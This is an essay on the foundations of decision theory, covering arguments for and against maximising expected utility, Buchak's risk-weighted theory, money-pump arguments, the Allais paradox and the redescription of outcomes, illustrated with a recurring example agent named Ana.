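1. *Dominance*: if one act has a better outcome than another in every state of the world, she ought to prefer it.
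2. *Matching states*: if two acts have the same outcomes in equally probable states, she ought to be indifferent between them. Winning €100 if a coin lands heads is as good as winning €100 if a die shows an odd number.
3. *Trade-offs*: suppose one act is better than another by some amount in certain states, worse by the same amount in equally probable states, and otherwise equal. She ought to be indifferent between them.

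If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. The toss for €100 is €50 better on heads, and €50 worse on tails, than getting €50 whichever way the coin lands, so she ought to be indifferent between the toss and the €50. By dominance, she ought to prefer €50 either way to €30 either way. So she ought to prefer the toss to the €30.

The 60% ticket for €100 takes more steps. We can think of it as ten equally likely cases, six of which pay €100. Twelve transfers of €20 from winning cases to losing ones turn it into a sure €60, so she ought to prefer the ticket to €40.

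If v were √x, we would have to transfer equal amounts of v instead of equal sums of money. The toss for €100 would then be as good as a sure €25, so Ana should take the €30.

Easwaran proves that, under standard assumptions about probabilities and utilities, these steps never require contradictory preferences. If we can also divide states finely enough, the steps yield every strict preference that expected utility theory requires between gambles whose possible utilities have upper and lower limits.

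They also apply to some cases that the standard theory leaves undecided. Suppose the payoffs in the St Petersburg game are units of utility, and a second game pays one unit more at every stage. Both games have infinite expected utility, but Easwaran's theory implies that Ana should prefer the second, even if the two games use different coins. The method can also help someone who can't compare every pair of outcomes. A man may be unable to say whether life as a soldier would be better than life as a priest, but able to compare sums of money within each career.

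To keep the steps consistent, Easwaran requires the first act to be better in *every* state, not just better in some and never worse. Suppose an infinitely thin dart is thrown at a line. By the trade-off rule, getting nothing is as good as winning one unit if the dart lands in the left half, including the midpoint, and losing one if it lands in the right. We can then make the opposite trade with the midpoint counted in the right half, since a single point has no effect on the probabilities. Together, the trades leave a prize of two units at the midpoint and nothing anywhere else. Ana ought to be indifferent between this act and getting nothing, but the weaker requirement would have her prefer it, because it is better at one point and worse at none.

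A greater difficulty is that the trade-off rule assumes something a cautious person denies. The first two steps leave open the choice between one unit of utility for certain and a coin toss for three, and the third settles it by treating a gain of €50 on heads as exact compensation for a loss of €50 on tails. If Ana cares most about how badly things might go, she may reject this, because the loss would leave her with nothing. Easwaran acknowledges that the rule conflicts with Buchak's theory, and suspects that a modified rule could produce an extension of her theory instead.

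Easwaran also leaves open what makes two differences in value equal, and allows that the answer might lead back to representation theorems. A realist could answer by asking Ana to compare improvements, as Alt proposed. But if she says that going from €0 to €50 matters exactly as much as going from €50 to €100, she hasn't said that she would risk one for an equal chance of the other.

### Values as estimates

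Another argument for the rule appeals to accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce argued that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are closer to the truth whatever happens. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) defends the expected utility rule against Buchak's alternative, partly by applying similar reasoning to the values of acts. He treats the value Ana assigns to an act as an estimate of the utility it will actually bring.

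Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* illustrates the argument with two bets on a fair coin. One pays 100 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who takes the average payoff would value each bet at 50, while someone who squares the probabilities would value each at 25. Once the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so we can add up the squared errors in each person's valuations.

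| Rule | Value of each bet | Squared error for the winning bet | Squared error for the losing bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Squared weights | 25 | 5,625 | 625 | 6,250 |

The totals are the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the averager's estimates are better in both cases. Pettigrew proves that if someone does not value acts at their expected utility, there is another set of estimates that, taken together, is closer to the truth in every state.

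This doesn't mean that the cautious person *chooses* badly in every state. If she can also have 50 units for certain, she takes them, and neither bet would give her more on both heads and tails. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which makes large errors count disproportionately. If we added the errors without squaring them, both rules would have a total of 100.

When she is considering only the bet on heads, raising her estimate from 25 makes it more accurate if the coin lands heads but less accurate if it lands tails. Pettigrew's theorem still supplies a rival set of credences and estimates that is more accurate overall in both cases, because he also counts errors in credences. But the rival must have a different credence in heads, even though she knows the coin is fair. That credence also depends on the arbitrary choice of unit for utility. In the nearest such rival, it is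 about 0.42 if the win counts as one unit and about 0.25 if it counts as 100.

Buchak replies that a cautious person cares more about being accurate when an act turns out badly than when it turns out well. More fundamentally, she holds that the value of an act is an assessment of how good it is as a means to the agent's ends, compared with the alternatives, rather than an estimate of how things will turn out. She concedes that on her theory we can't describe people as trying to estimate the values of acts accurately, if accuracy doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are relatively good or bad.

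Ana could accept Pettigrew's argument about estimates without changing her choice. She could say that her best estimate of what the toss will bring is 50 units and still prefer 30 units for certain, because she also cares about the possibility of getting nothing. To show that she is wrong, Pettigrew would need to show that she should rank acts by her estimates alone.

### Caution as a choice of means

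Buchak thinks Ana need not maximise expected utility. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she separates reasons that concern a gamble's outcomes one at a time, such as wanting each extra dollar less than the last, from reasons that concern the gamble as a whole, such as its worst case or the spread of its outcomes.

A result by Matthew Rabin suggests that many people do care about the gamble as a whole. Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich she was. If her utility curve explains this, then an extra dollar must lose at least one eleventh of its value to her with every $210 she gains. Once she is $21,000 richer, a dollar matters less than a ten-thousandth as much. Rabin's theorem implies that she must refuse any coin toss that might cost her $1,000, even if she could win a billion, and hardly anyone would do that. Someone with linear utility and squared weights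 also refuses the small toss, but she accepts a toss that might cost her $1,000 if she could win more than $3,000.

This is evidence about what people are like, and people might be irrational. Buchak argues that caution is rational, starting from the idea that decision theory is about taking the means to one's ends. To do this, Ana has to judge how much she values each end and how likely each act is to achieve it. But those judgements do not settle whether she should take something fairly good for certain or risk it for something better, so she also has to decide how much risk of doing worse to accept for a chance of doing better.

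Two people who both want as much money as possible, and who agree about all the probabilities, could still disagree about how to pursue it. One might think it best to secure a moderate sum, and the other to take a chance on a large one. Buchak argues that both are taking means to the same end. Expected utility theory assumes that only one way of making this decision is rational, and she thinks its supporters need to argue for that.

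According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences but denies that it is necessary. So if Buchak is right, Ana may maximise expected v but doesn't have to.

Ana must still prefer better outcomes and better chances of them, and apply the same attitude to risk across all her choices. But if nothing else about the relation between means and ends is up to her, it is harder to see why her attitude to risk should be. If she wants €100 more than three times as much as she wants €30, a defender of averaging will say that she gives the €100 too little weight by refusing the toss. Buchak can reply that Ana gives it a different weight because she would get it only if she were lucky. Neither can convince the other by appealing to v, since they agree about how much Ana wants each sum.

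The philosopher Rachael Briggs points out that people who follow Buchak's theory can't simplify decisions by valuing parts of a gamble separately. For example, suppose Ana uses squared weights and someone offers her €36 instead of nothing if a coin lands tails. If heads pays €100, this raises the value of the toss to her by €27. If heads pays nothing, it raises it by only €9. She therefore has to know what heads pays before she can decide how much to pay for an improvement on tails. Someone who averages v can ignore heads, because the improvement is worth €18 to her in both cases. This makes averaging more convenient, but it doesn't show that following Buchak's theory is irrational.

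### Could the caution belong in the outcomes?

Defenders of expected utility often reply that if Ana cares about risk, we should include this in our description of the outcomes. If she gambles and loses, she might end up with nothing and also regret turning down €30. Suppose the regret would be as bad for her as losing €45. The toss is then worth only 0.5 × €100 − 0.5 × €45 = €27.50, so she should take the €30.

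This is right if she would feel that regret. Philosophers disagree about when we may distinguish outcomes this way, and Buchak describes three proposals. Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier requires that the agent actually prefer one, and Philip Pettit requires that the outcomes differ in some property the agent desires or wants to avoid. If Ana says that having nothing would be equally bad however it came about, then Dreier's and Pettit's rules don't allow us to add the regret. Broome's rule might allow it if it would be rational for her to mind the difference, but then we would be explaining her choice by something she doesn't care about.

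Pettigrew has a more general method, which doesn't depend on feelings like regret. In a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he agrees with Buchak about which preferences are rational, but thinks she is wrong about how the attitudes behind them should combine. A second post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), redescribes the outcomes so that anyone who follows her theory maximises expected utility after all. Each new outcome combines an old outcome with the act that led to it, so €36 from one gamble can have a different utility from €36 from another.

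In the coin toss between €100 and €36, with linear utility and squared weights, the €100 contributes 0.25 to the toss's value and the €36 contributes 0.27. To get the same contributions by averaging, we have to give "€100 from this toss" a utility of 0.5 and "€36 from this toss" a utility of 0.54, so the smaller prize has the higher utility.

Buchak's main objection is that even this ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Subtracting 0.36 from all of Ana's original utilities only moves the zero and leaves her preferences unchanged. But when we redescribe the outcomes again, "€100 from this toss" has a utility of 0.32 and "€36 from this toss" has a utility of 0, so the larger prize now ranks higher. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes Ana prefers, the new utilities do not reliably represent it. Buchak concludes that these utilities mix desire for outcomes with attitude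 to risk, which we can understand separately.

The redescription is especially unhelpful to a realist who wants to know why Ana should maximise the average of v, because Pettigrew's method shows that her choices maximise the average of something else. She doesn't want €36 more than €100, whichever toss they come from. A realist could instead say that Ana also wants security, and that v should include it. But then we would need evidence of this desire apart from her choices among gambles. Otherwise v would become whatever makes her choices maximise its average.

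### Desire as what makes sense of choice

For a functionalist, the norm might need less defence, because how desires lead to choices is part of what makes them desires. If Ana's attitude to €100 never made her more inclined to choose acts that might bring it, we would have little reason to call that attitude a desire.

The philosopher Donald Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for working out what someone believes, wants and means from her behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis stated one of the principles that guide this process, the Rationalization Principle, which holds that rational agents act to maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires. Lewis thought this was close to true by definition. On this view, we find out what Ana wants partly by assuming that she maximises expected utility, rather than first discovering what she wants and then asking whether she should maximise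 its expectation.

But hardly anyone follows the rule exactly, and we can still understand people. Buchak's solution is to interpret a person's preferences as a whole. We find the set of preferences that obeys the axioms and is closest to the person's own, then attribute the corresponding desires to them. An occasional slip, like leaving an umbrella at home once, doesn't change what we take them to want. To act is to *aim* at taking the means to one's ends, and people can fail to do what they aim to do.

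This allows Ana to make mistakes, as long as they are exceptions. Meacham and Weisberg's Jones could on one occasion pour away whisky he wants. But if his preferences always matched the puritan's, and he never said or felt anything to the contrary, a functionalist would conclude that he doesn't want the whisky.

Someone who departs from the rule systematically is harder to interpret. Suppose Ana says that she wants every euro equally, and uses squared weights. Her choices then fit the square-root curve except in more complicated cases, such as the toss between €100 and €36. Buchak mentions several ways to decide which orderly preferences are closest to a person's own. If we change as few of Ana's preferences as possible, we will probably attribute the square-root curve to her and treat the more complicated cases as slips. If we give more weight to what she says, we will conclude that her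 desires are linear and that a great many of her choices about risk are mistakes. The first interpretation contradicts her account of what she wants, and the second is hard to reconcile with the idea that desires are whatever makes sense of her choices.

Buchak acknowledges that her method lets us attribute only consistent desires to people, though their preferences may sometimes fail to match those desires. Preference reversals are a difficult case because a person might regularly choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Buchak suggests that if someone's preferences fall into two orderly groups, we could say that she is of two minds. We could also give priority to one kind of evidence and infer the person's desires from that. But if her preferences keep changing with how we present the options, she may have no stable desires to discover.

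Functionalism also doesn't explain why the rule should be averaging. Buchak observes that interpreting people as expected utility maximisers assumes that taking the means to one's ends consists in maximising expected utility, which her own theory disputes. An interpreter who used the risk-weighted rule could say that Ana wants every euro equally, as she claims, that she is cautious about risk, and that her choices among gambles contain no mistakes.

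## Can the preference axioms be defended without appeal to utility?

Ana's cycle among the three flats looks like a mistake, but a constructivist can't say that it lowers her utility, since no utility function fits her preferences. A defence of the axioms has to start from the preferences themselves. Defenders usually try to show that someone who breaks an axiom can end up worse off by her own preferences.

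### Transitivity

Ana prefers the large flat to the medium one, the medium one to the small one, and the small one to the large one. Suppose she rents the large flat from a landlord who owns all three. The landlord offers to swap it for the small flat, and she accepts. The landlord then offers to swap the small flat for the medium one, and she accepts again. Finally, the landlord offers to swap the medium flat for the large one if she pays €5, and she accepts because she would pay more than that for the swap. She now has the flat she started with and €5 less, and the landlord can repeat the offers. This argument, called a *money pump*, relies on her preferences among flats and her preference for more money, so a constructivist can use it.

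Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this version fails against anyone who looks ahead. If Ana knows all three offers are coming, she can see that she would accept the last one. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with the large flat and €5 less, and she prefers the small flat to that. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

A different series of offers catches her even if she looks ahead:

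1. She can pay €5 to keep the large flat and end the matter.
2. If she refuses, she can swap the large flat for the medium one.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for the small one.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers the small flat to the large one. Refusing the second would therefore get her the small flat, and she prefers the medium one, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get her the medium flat, and she would rather have the large one, even at a cost of €5. So she accepts the first offer and pays €5 for the large flat, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

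Reasoning backwards like this can require people to trust that they will be rational in the future even after they have acted irrationally, which is hard to defend. Gustafsson avoids this problem because the recommended choice at each stage ends the series, so he only needs to assume that Ana is rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as she has not made an irrational choice.

Few people will ever meet such a landlord. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force them to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Buchak describes the defect that a money pump is supposed to expose as internal, since Ana values the same thing differently when she sees it as a series of trades than when she sees it as a package.

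Transitivity also covers indifference, which makes the argument harder. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but who can tell three from one and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit. We can create one by letting a spinner with three sections decide how many lumps she gets:

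| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second gamble | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third gamble | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first gamble is as good for her as the second on red and green, and better on blue. If she ought to prefer a gamble that is better in one case and never worse, she ought to prefer the first to the second. By the same reasoning, she ought to prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a cycle. But if the three colours are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same chances of the same cups. She could reasonably say that they are equally good and reject the principle that implies otherwise.

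### The Allais choices

Independence is more controversial because many people break it and see nothing wrong with doing so. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. His prizes were in francs, but we can use €1 million and €5 million. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and Ana chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
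|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Suppose that she chooses A, because she doesn't want to risk losing a certain fortune. She then chooses D, because she will probably win nothing anyway and a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance. If she maximises expected utility, her preference for A over B means that

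u(€1m) > 0.10u(€5m) + 0.89u(€1m) + 0.01u(€0).

Subtracting 0.89u(€1m) from both sides gives

0.11u(€1m) > 0.10u(€5m) + 0.01u(€0).

Her preference for D over C means that

0.10u(€5m) + 0.90u(€0) > 0.11u(€1m) + 0.89u(€0),

and subtracting 0.89u(€0) gives

0.10u(€5m) + 0.01u(€0) > 0.11u(€1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so no utility function fits both choices. The choices violate independence because A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

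How many people choose this way depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the highest. According to the accepted manuscript, which reports 83 experiments, people with hypothetical prizes chose A and D about three times as often as the opposite violation, B and C. With real prizes, B and C was slightly more common than A and D.

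People's choices also depend on how the gambles are presented. In experiments that John Conlisk published in 1989, with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of people chose A and D and 7% chose B and C when they saw the plain probabilities. When Conlisk divided the same gambles into steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. Some of the violations may therefore result from confusion about what the options have in common.

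Allais's other example is the *common-ratio effect*. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides the chances in the first by four, so no utility function fits these choices either. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses a challenge to this finding from McGranaghan and colleagues, who in 2024 asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them and found no systematic effect.

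Noise in people's choices can produce the common-ratio pattern even when their underlying utilities never change. Suppose someone's expected utility for a sure $3,000 is 0.1 higher than for the riskier option, and her choices follow the logit model with s = 0.05. She chooses the $3,000 about 88% of the time. In the second pair, the safer option's advantage shrinks to 0.025, so she chooses it only 62% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will show the common-ratio pattern in 33% of trials and its reverse in 7%.

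Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore count an option as preferred only if people choose it more than half the time. This person passes that test. By the same standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies still show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, which cover a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each appear about 10% of the time.

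The violations may also be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that for one set of such gambles, shifting the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 removes the conflict with people's choices as prospect theory models them.

### Independence over time

None of this shows whether Ana is wrong to choose A and D. In 1988 Peter Hammond argued that she is, by considering decisions made in stages. As Buchak explains, he assumed that people value acts only for their consequences, added some plausible principles about sequences of choices, and derived the axioms of expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result means that people who don't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or influenced by something other than consequences.

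Suppose that someone draws the ticket and tells Ana only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets the outcome in the last column, which is €1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it isn't, she chooses between €1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million. By then the last column has been ruled out, so if she considers only the consequences that are still possible, she must make the same choice in both problems. But because she prefers A and D, she plans to take the sure million in the first problem and the gamble in the second, so she will not carry out her plan in one of them.

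If she would take the sure million, then in the second problem she would rather choose before she hears anything about the ticket, because the news would lead her to replace D with C. Buchak mentions Peter Wakker's argument that violating one of the axioms leads people to avoid free information in this way.

Gustafsson turns the Allais choices into a money pump. Suppose Ana will get C if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, she can pay €2 to swap C for D or B for A, and she prefers D to C and A to B by more than €2. She can therefore predict that she will pay €2 to swap however the coin lands.

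But the swaps don't change her overall chances. C on heads and B on tails gives her a 50% chance of €1 million, a 5% chance of €5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does D on heads and A on tails. If someone offers before the toss to cancel the later offers for a €1 fee, she should accept, because she would lose €1 instead of €2 and have the same chances of every prize. She has then paid €1 to keep what she could have kept by refusing every offer.

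The table compares what Gustafsson needs for these arguments with what he needs to show that preferences should be complete.

| Assumption | Cycles | Allais choices | Gaps in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks ahead and expects to choose rationally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the options still open to her matter, not earlier plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what she could keep for nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
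| The series of offers is possible, and preferences that fail in one possible situation are irrational in all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If she prefers one option to another, she would pay at least a little for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Given the same chances of the same prizes, she prefers the smaller fee | No | Yes | No |
| Further principles about options that she can't compare | No | No | Yes |

The assumption about fees concerns gambles with the same risks, so even a cautious person can accept it, and Buchak's defence of caution is no reason to reject it. To establish the full independence axiom, rather than just condemn the Allais choices, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness and transitivity.

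### Sticking to a plan

The assumption that earlier plans don't matter is the most contested. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out even if she would have chosen differently without it, which is known as *resolute choice*. Before the coin toss, Ana decides to refuse every offer, then does so and pays nothing. The same policy would also protect her in the landlord example.

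Gustafsson asks what the agent is thinking when the coin has landed heads and she holds C. If she still prefers D, she is choosing against her own preference, which already takes account of everything she cares about. The plan was a good way to avoid paying for nothing, but if she now prefers D even at a cost of €2, keeping C no longer serves her.

Perhaps adopting the plan changed her preference. But then she had to give up her original preferences to escape the pump, which suggests something was wrong with them. Or perhaps the plan made her unable to accept the offer. It seems implausible that making a plan could do this by itself, and if it can, she had an extra option at the start that the original problem didn't include. Finally, she may care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan have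 lapsed.

The reply to someone who chooses against her preference is strong, but it probably won't persuade anyone who already rejects independence. Independence requires Ana to ignore tickets 12–100 because they pay the same whichever option she takes. The assumption about plans requires her to ignore prizes she might have won but no longer can. Someone can reject both for much the same reason if she thinks that what might have happened affects how good a risk is. The drawback is that she must sometimes turn down an option she would otherwise prefer at that moment.

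A constructivist who equates preference with choice cannot use this defence in the same form. If Ana keeps C after the coin lands heads, then by definition she prefers C at that point. Her preferences therefore have to depend on her past, and we can no longer infer them from her choice when someone simply offers her C or D.

### Completeness

For anyone who equates preference with choice, completeness is almost automatic. If Ana has to choose between a job in Lisbon and one in Paris, she will choose one. But she may do so without judging either job to be at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements people make without requiring a judgement about every pair.

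Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If Ana were indifferent between the jobs, an extra €100 in Lisbon would make her prefer that job, but if she can't compare them, she may still have no preference.

A simple money pump doesn't work well against her. She might swap Lisbon for Paris, then swap Paris for Lisbon and pay €1, since she has no preference against either step. But nothing forces her to take the second step, and if she stops in Paris she has lost nothing. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series. She starts with the Lisbon job and gets these offers, each only if she has refused the ones before:

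1. Pay €1 to keep Lisbon and end the matter.
2. Pay €2 to keep Lisbon and end the matter.
3. Swap Lisbon for Paris.
4. Swap Lisbon for Paris and pay €1.

She might accept or refuse the last offer, so refusing the third could leave her with Paris less €1. It could not get her anything she prefers to Paris, so if she is cautious, she accepts it. At the second offer, she would be choosing between Lisbon less €2 and Paris. She can't compare those either, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first could then leave her with Lisbon less €2 and could not get her anything she prefers to Lisbon less €1, so she pays the €1.

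Resolute choice is a much better reply to this pump than to the others. Ana can plan to refuse all four offers and do so without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson objects that when she reaches the last offer, she has no reason to keep to the plan. But she has no reason to break it either, and if she is confident that she will keep to it, it is hard to see why she should pay €1 as a precaution. The least convincing feature of Gustafsson's case for caution is that it is meant to hold whatever she expects to do.

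Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*. A person's preferences may have gaps, but they must be *coherently extendible*, meaning that she could fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality. Suppose Ana prefers Lisbon with an extra €100 to Lisbon without it, and can't compare either with Paris. She could consistently rank Paris above both, below both or between them, so she meets Jeffrey's requirement.

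The requirement still rules out a lot. If Ana prefers A to B and D to C and has no other preferences about those gambles, no way of filling the gaps in her preferences will satisfy independence. Nor will any way of filling them make her cycle of preferences over flats transitive. Without completeness, she loses a single utility function, since different ways of filling the gaps give different ones.

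Continuity has only a limited defence of this kind. Suppose Ana prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death for the second bar. Gustafsson shows that someone could charge her a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk. He calls this almost a money pump. But her payment does remove the risk, and some people will think that worth the price.

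### What counts as the same outcome?

So far, we have described the outcomes of the Allais gambles only by how much money Ana gets. She might object that winning nothing with B is worse than winning nothing with D, because with B she has turned down a certain million. If we treat these as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. For example, suppose €5 million has a utility of 1, €1 million 0.9, winning nothing 0, and winning nothing after refusing a certain million −0.5. Then the expected utility of A is 0.9 and that of B is 0.1 + 0.801 − 0.005 = 0.896, while that of C is 0.099 and that of D is 0.1. Ana therefore maximises expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C.

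Koch, Imai and Strzalecki generalise this approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) by including in each outcome what the rejected options would have led to. They prove that someone who maximises expected utility over these richer outcomes obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even if her choices seem to violate them when we describe only what she actually gets.

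The axioms then permit some very strange choices. Koch and colleagues discuss someone who must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The player values surviving only if the other gun would have been fatal, and values it half as much with the safer gun. If the two guns are independent, the riskier one is worth 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one is worth ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. So the player chooses the riskier gun and breaks no axiom. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities can be sensible elsewhere. A judge deciding whether to impose bail might care more about the harm it causes than about the harm it prevents.

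Redescribing outcomes can also remove cycles. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home when Rome was the alternative is a different outcome from staying at home when mountaineering was. But we could redescribe the outcomes in the same way for Ana's flats, or for any other cycle.

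Under Broome's limit, two outcomes differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The traveller might reasonably think that he is a coward if he stays at home to avoid the mountain, but not if he stays at home to avoid Rome, which would justify treating these as two different outcomes. Ana has no comparable reason to value the large flat differently depending on which other flat is on offer, so her cycle remains a violation.

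The Allais choices are harder to judge. If Ana would really regret losing with B, her choices may obey independence after all. If not, she has to explain why a missed opportunity should matter in itself. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the strategy in this case and others, and accept that some counterexamples to the axioms have normative force.

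Broome's limit gives the axioms content again, but it relies on judgements about which preferences are rational. Gustafsson, who uses a similar rule, acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. A constructivist can accept the departure, but can then no longer say that the axiom norm requires only consistency.

### Inferring outcomes and desires from the same choices

The problem is worse if choices are our only evidence. Schwarz (2019), in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who takes an apple when he could have had a banana. He may prefer apples, or he may have wanted to leave the banana for somebody else or to take whatever was on the left. We can't build up a ranking if we describe the options in enough detail to allow for everything he might care about, because no option then appears in two different choices. But if we describe them as just "apple"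 and "banana", we have already assumed what he cares about.

Ana's Allais choices leave us in the same position. She may care only about money and violate independence, or she may also care about regret and satisfy independence. We need her utilities to decide between these accounts, but we can't infer her utilities until we decide what the outcomes are. In a later post, Schwarz favours keeping the expected utility rule and constraining the utility function instead. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli consider this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret.

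Further experiments that vary the gambles can help show which redescription of the outcomes is right. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found that people in Allais-type experiments were averse to receiving nothing, and found little evidence that certainty had a special appeal. Assigning a very low utility to receiving nothing can't explain the Allais choices, since they contradict expected utility theory whatever that utility is. But if people mainly dislike gambles that might leave them with nothing, then regret at refusing a certain million is the wrong redescription for most of them.

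Some of the preferences that redescription requires can't show up in choices. To place "nothing after refusing a million" on Ana's utility scale, we would need to know how she ranks it against ordinary nothing. But we can't offer her a choice between the two, because the first is possible only after she has refused a million. For the same reason, the series of offers needed for a money pump may be impossible once each outcome includes the offers that led to it. We could still ask Ana whether losing would hurt more after she had turned down a million, and her answer would be evidence about how to describe the outcomes.

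## What should an agent do whose utilities are unsettled or unknown to her?

If we ask Ana whether losing would hurt more after she had turned down a million, she may say she has no idea. Perhaps there is an answer she hasn't discovered, as there is for someone who has never eaten a banana and wonders whether she would like one. Or perhaps nothing in her mind settles the question, in which case evidence won't help and she has to make up her mind.

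### Several ways to become consistent

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that people's attitudes often leave their preferences unsettled, and that this explains some violations of the axioms. Vague desires are one source of unsettled preferences. Suppose Ana wants a tasteful flat and is comparing a hundred flats that differ only in that each has one more ornate door handle than the next. The first is clearly tacky and the last is clearly tasteful. One door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so she is indifferent between neighbouring flats, but she prefers the last to the first. To satisfy transitivity, she must prefer some flat to its neighbour, but her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't settle which flat that is.

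Desires can also be precise one at a time without settling how to trade them off. Thoma compares three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | Small | Medium | Short |
| Flat 2 | Medium | Short | Long |
| Flat 3 | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who compares flats by counting advantages will prefer Flat 2 to Flat 1, Flat 3 to Flat 2, and Flat 1 to Flat 3. These preferences form a cycle, so she needs a different method, but she may have no view about how many square metres make up for ten more minutes on a train. Calling her indifferent between Flats 1 and 2 doesn't help. If Flat 2's building has flats of every size, there would have to be an exact size at which they become better than Flat 1, and her attitudes may not determine that size.

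Attitudes to risk can be unsettled too. Someone who makes the typical Allais choices can satisfy independence by making one choice more cautious or the other less cautious. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which change would better reflect that person's attitude to risk.

These cases are a problem for *preference purification*, the dominant method in economics for measuring the welfare of people who choose inconsistently. Economists who use it treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what each person would prefer without them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, for example, correct for loss aversion and probability weighting.

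Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this method treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside an error-prone psychological shell. Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015) gives the example of people choosing a snack to be delivered in a week. The hungrier they are now, the more likely they are to choose something filling, such as a Mars bar, over an apple, although today's hunger is irrelevant to next week's. Hunger plausibly makes them attend more to energy and less to health. To say which snack they truly prefer, we would need to know how much attention each attribute deserves. We can't settle this by giving every attribute equal attention, because we would first have to decide whether health and slimness count as one attribute or two. Sugden concludes that "true" preferences don't help explain what people choose.

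Someone who purifies preferences could drop the inner agent and say that the purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have. Thoma thinks this is the best version of the project but that it rests on a fallacy. Even if Ana ought to have some consistent set of preferences, it doesn't follow that there is a particular set she ought to have. Until she settles on one, her utilities are indeterminate within a range, and an economist who assigns her a single utility function has chosen for her. Thoma suspects that economists' own values then influence that choice. For example, writers on nudging tend to assume that people really want the healthier snack.

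This is convincing for vague desires and trade-offs, but the argument about risk depends on whether Ana ought to maximise her expected strength of desire. If she ought to, and has a precise strength of desire v for every sum of money, then v and the probabilities settle both Allais choices. If v is linear, she should take the gamble each time. Thoma's claim that Ana's attitude to risk may leave these choices open relies on the axioms permitting caution about v. A realist who accepts the narrow maximisation norm will therefore find less indeterminacy than Thoma does.

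Thoma also distinguishes two ways of becoming precise. Ana could refine her desires by deciding what she means by a tasteful flat, or she could draw an arbitrary line to make a choice while still wanting a tasteful flat as vaguely as before. A constructivist would say she has a precise utility function either way, but a realist would say that in the second case the function is more precise than her desires, however carefully we measured it.

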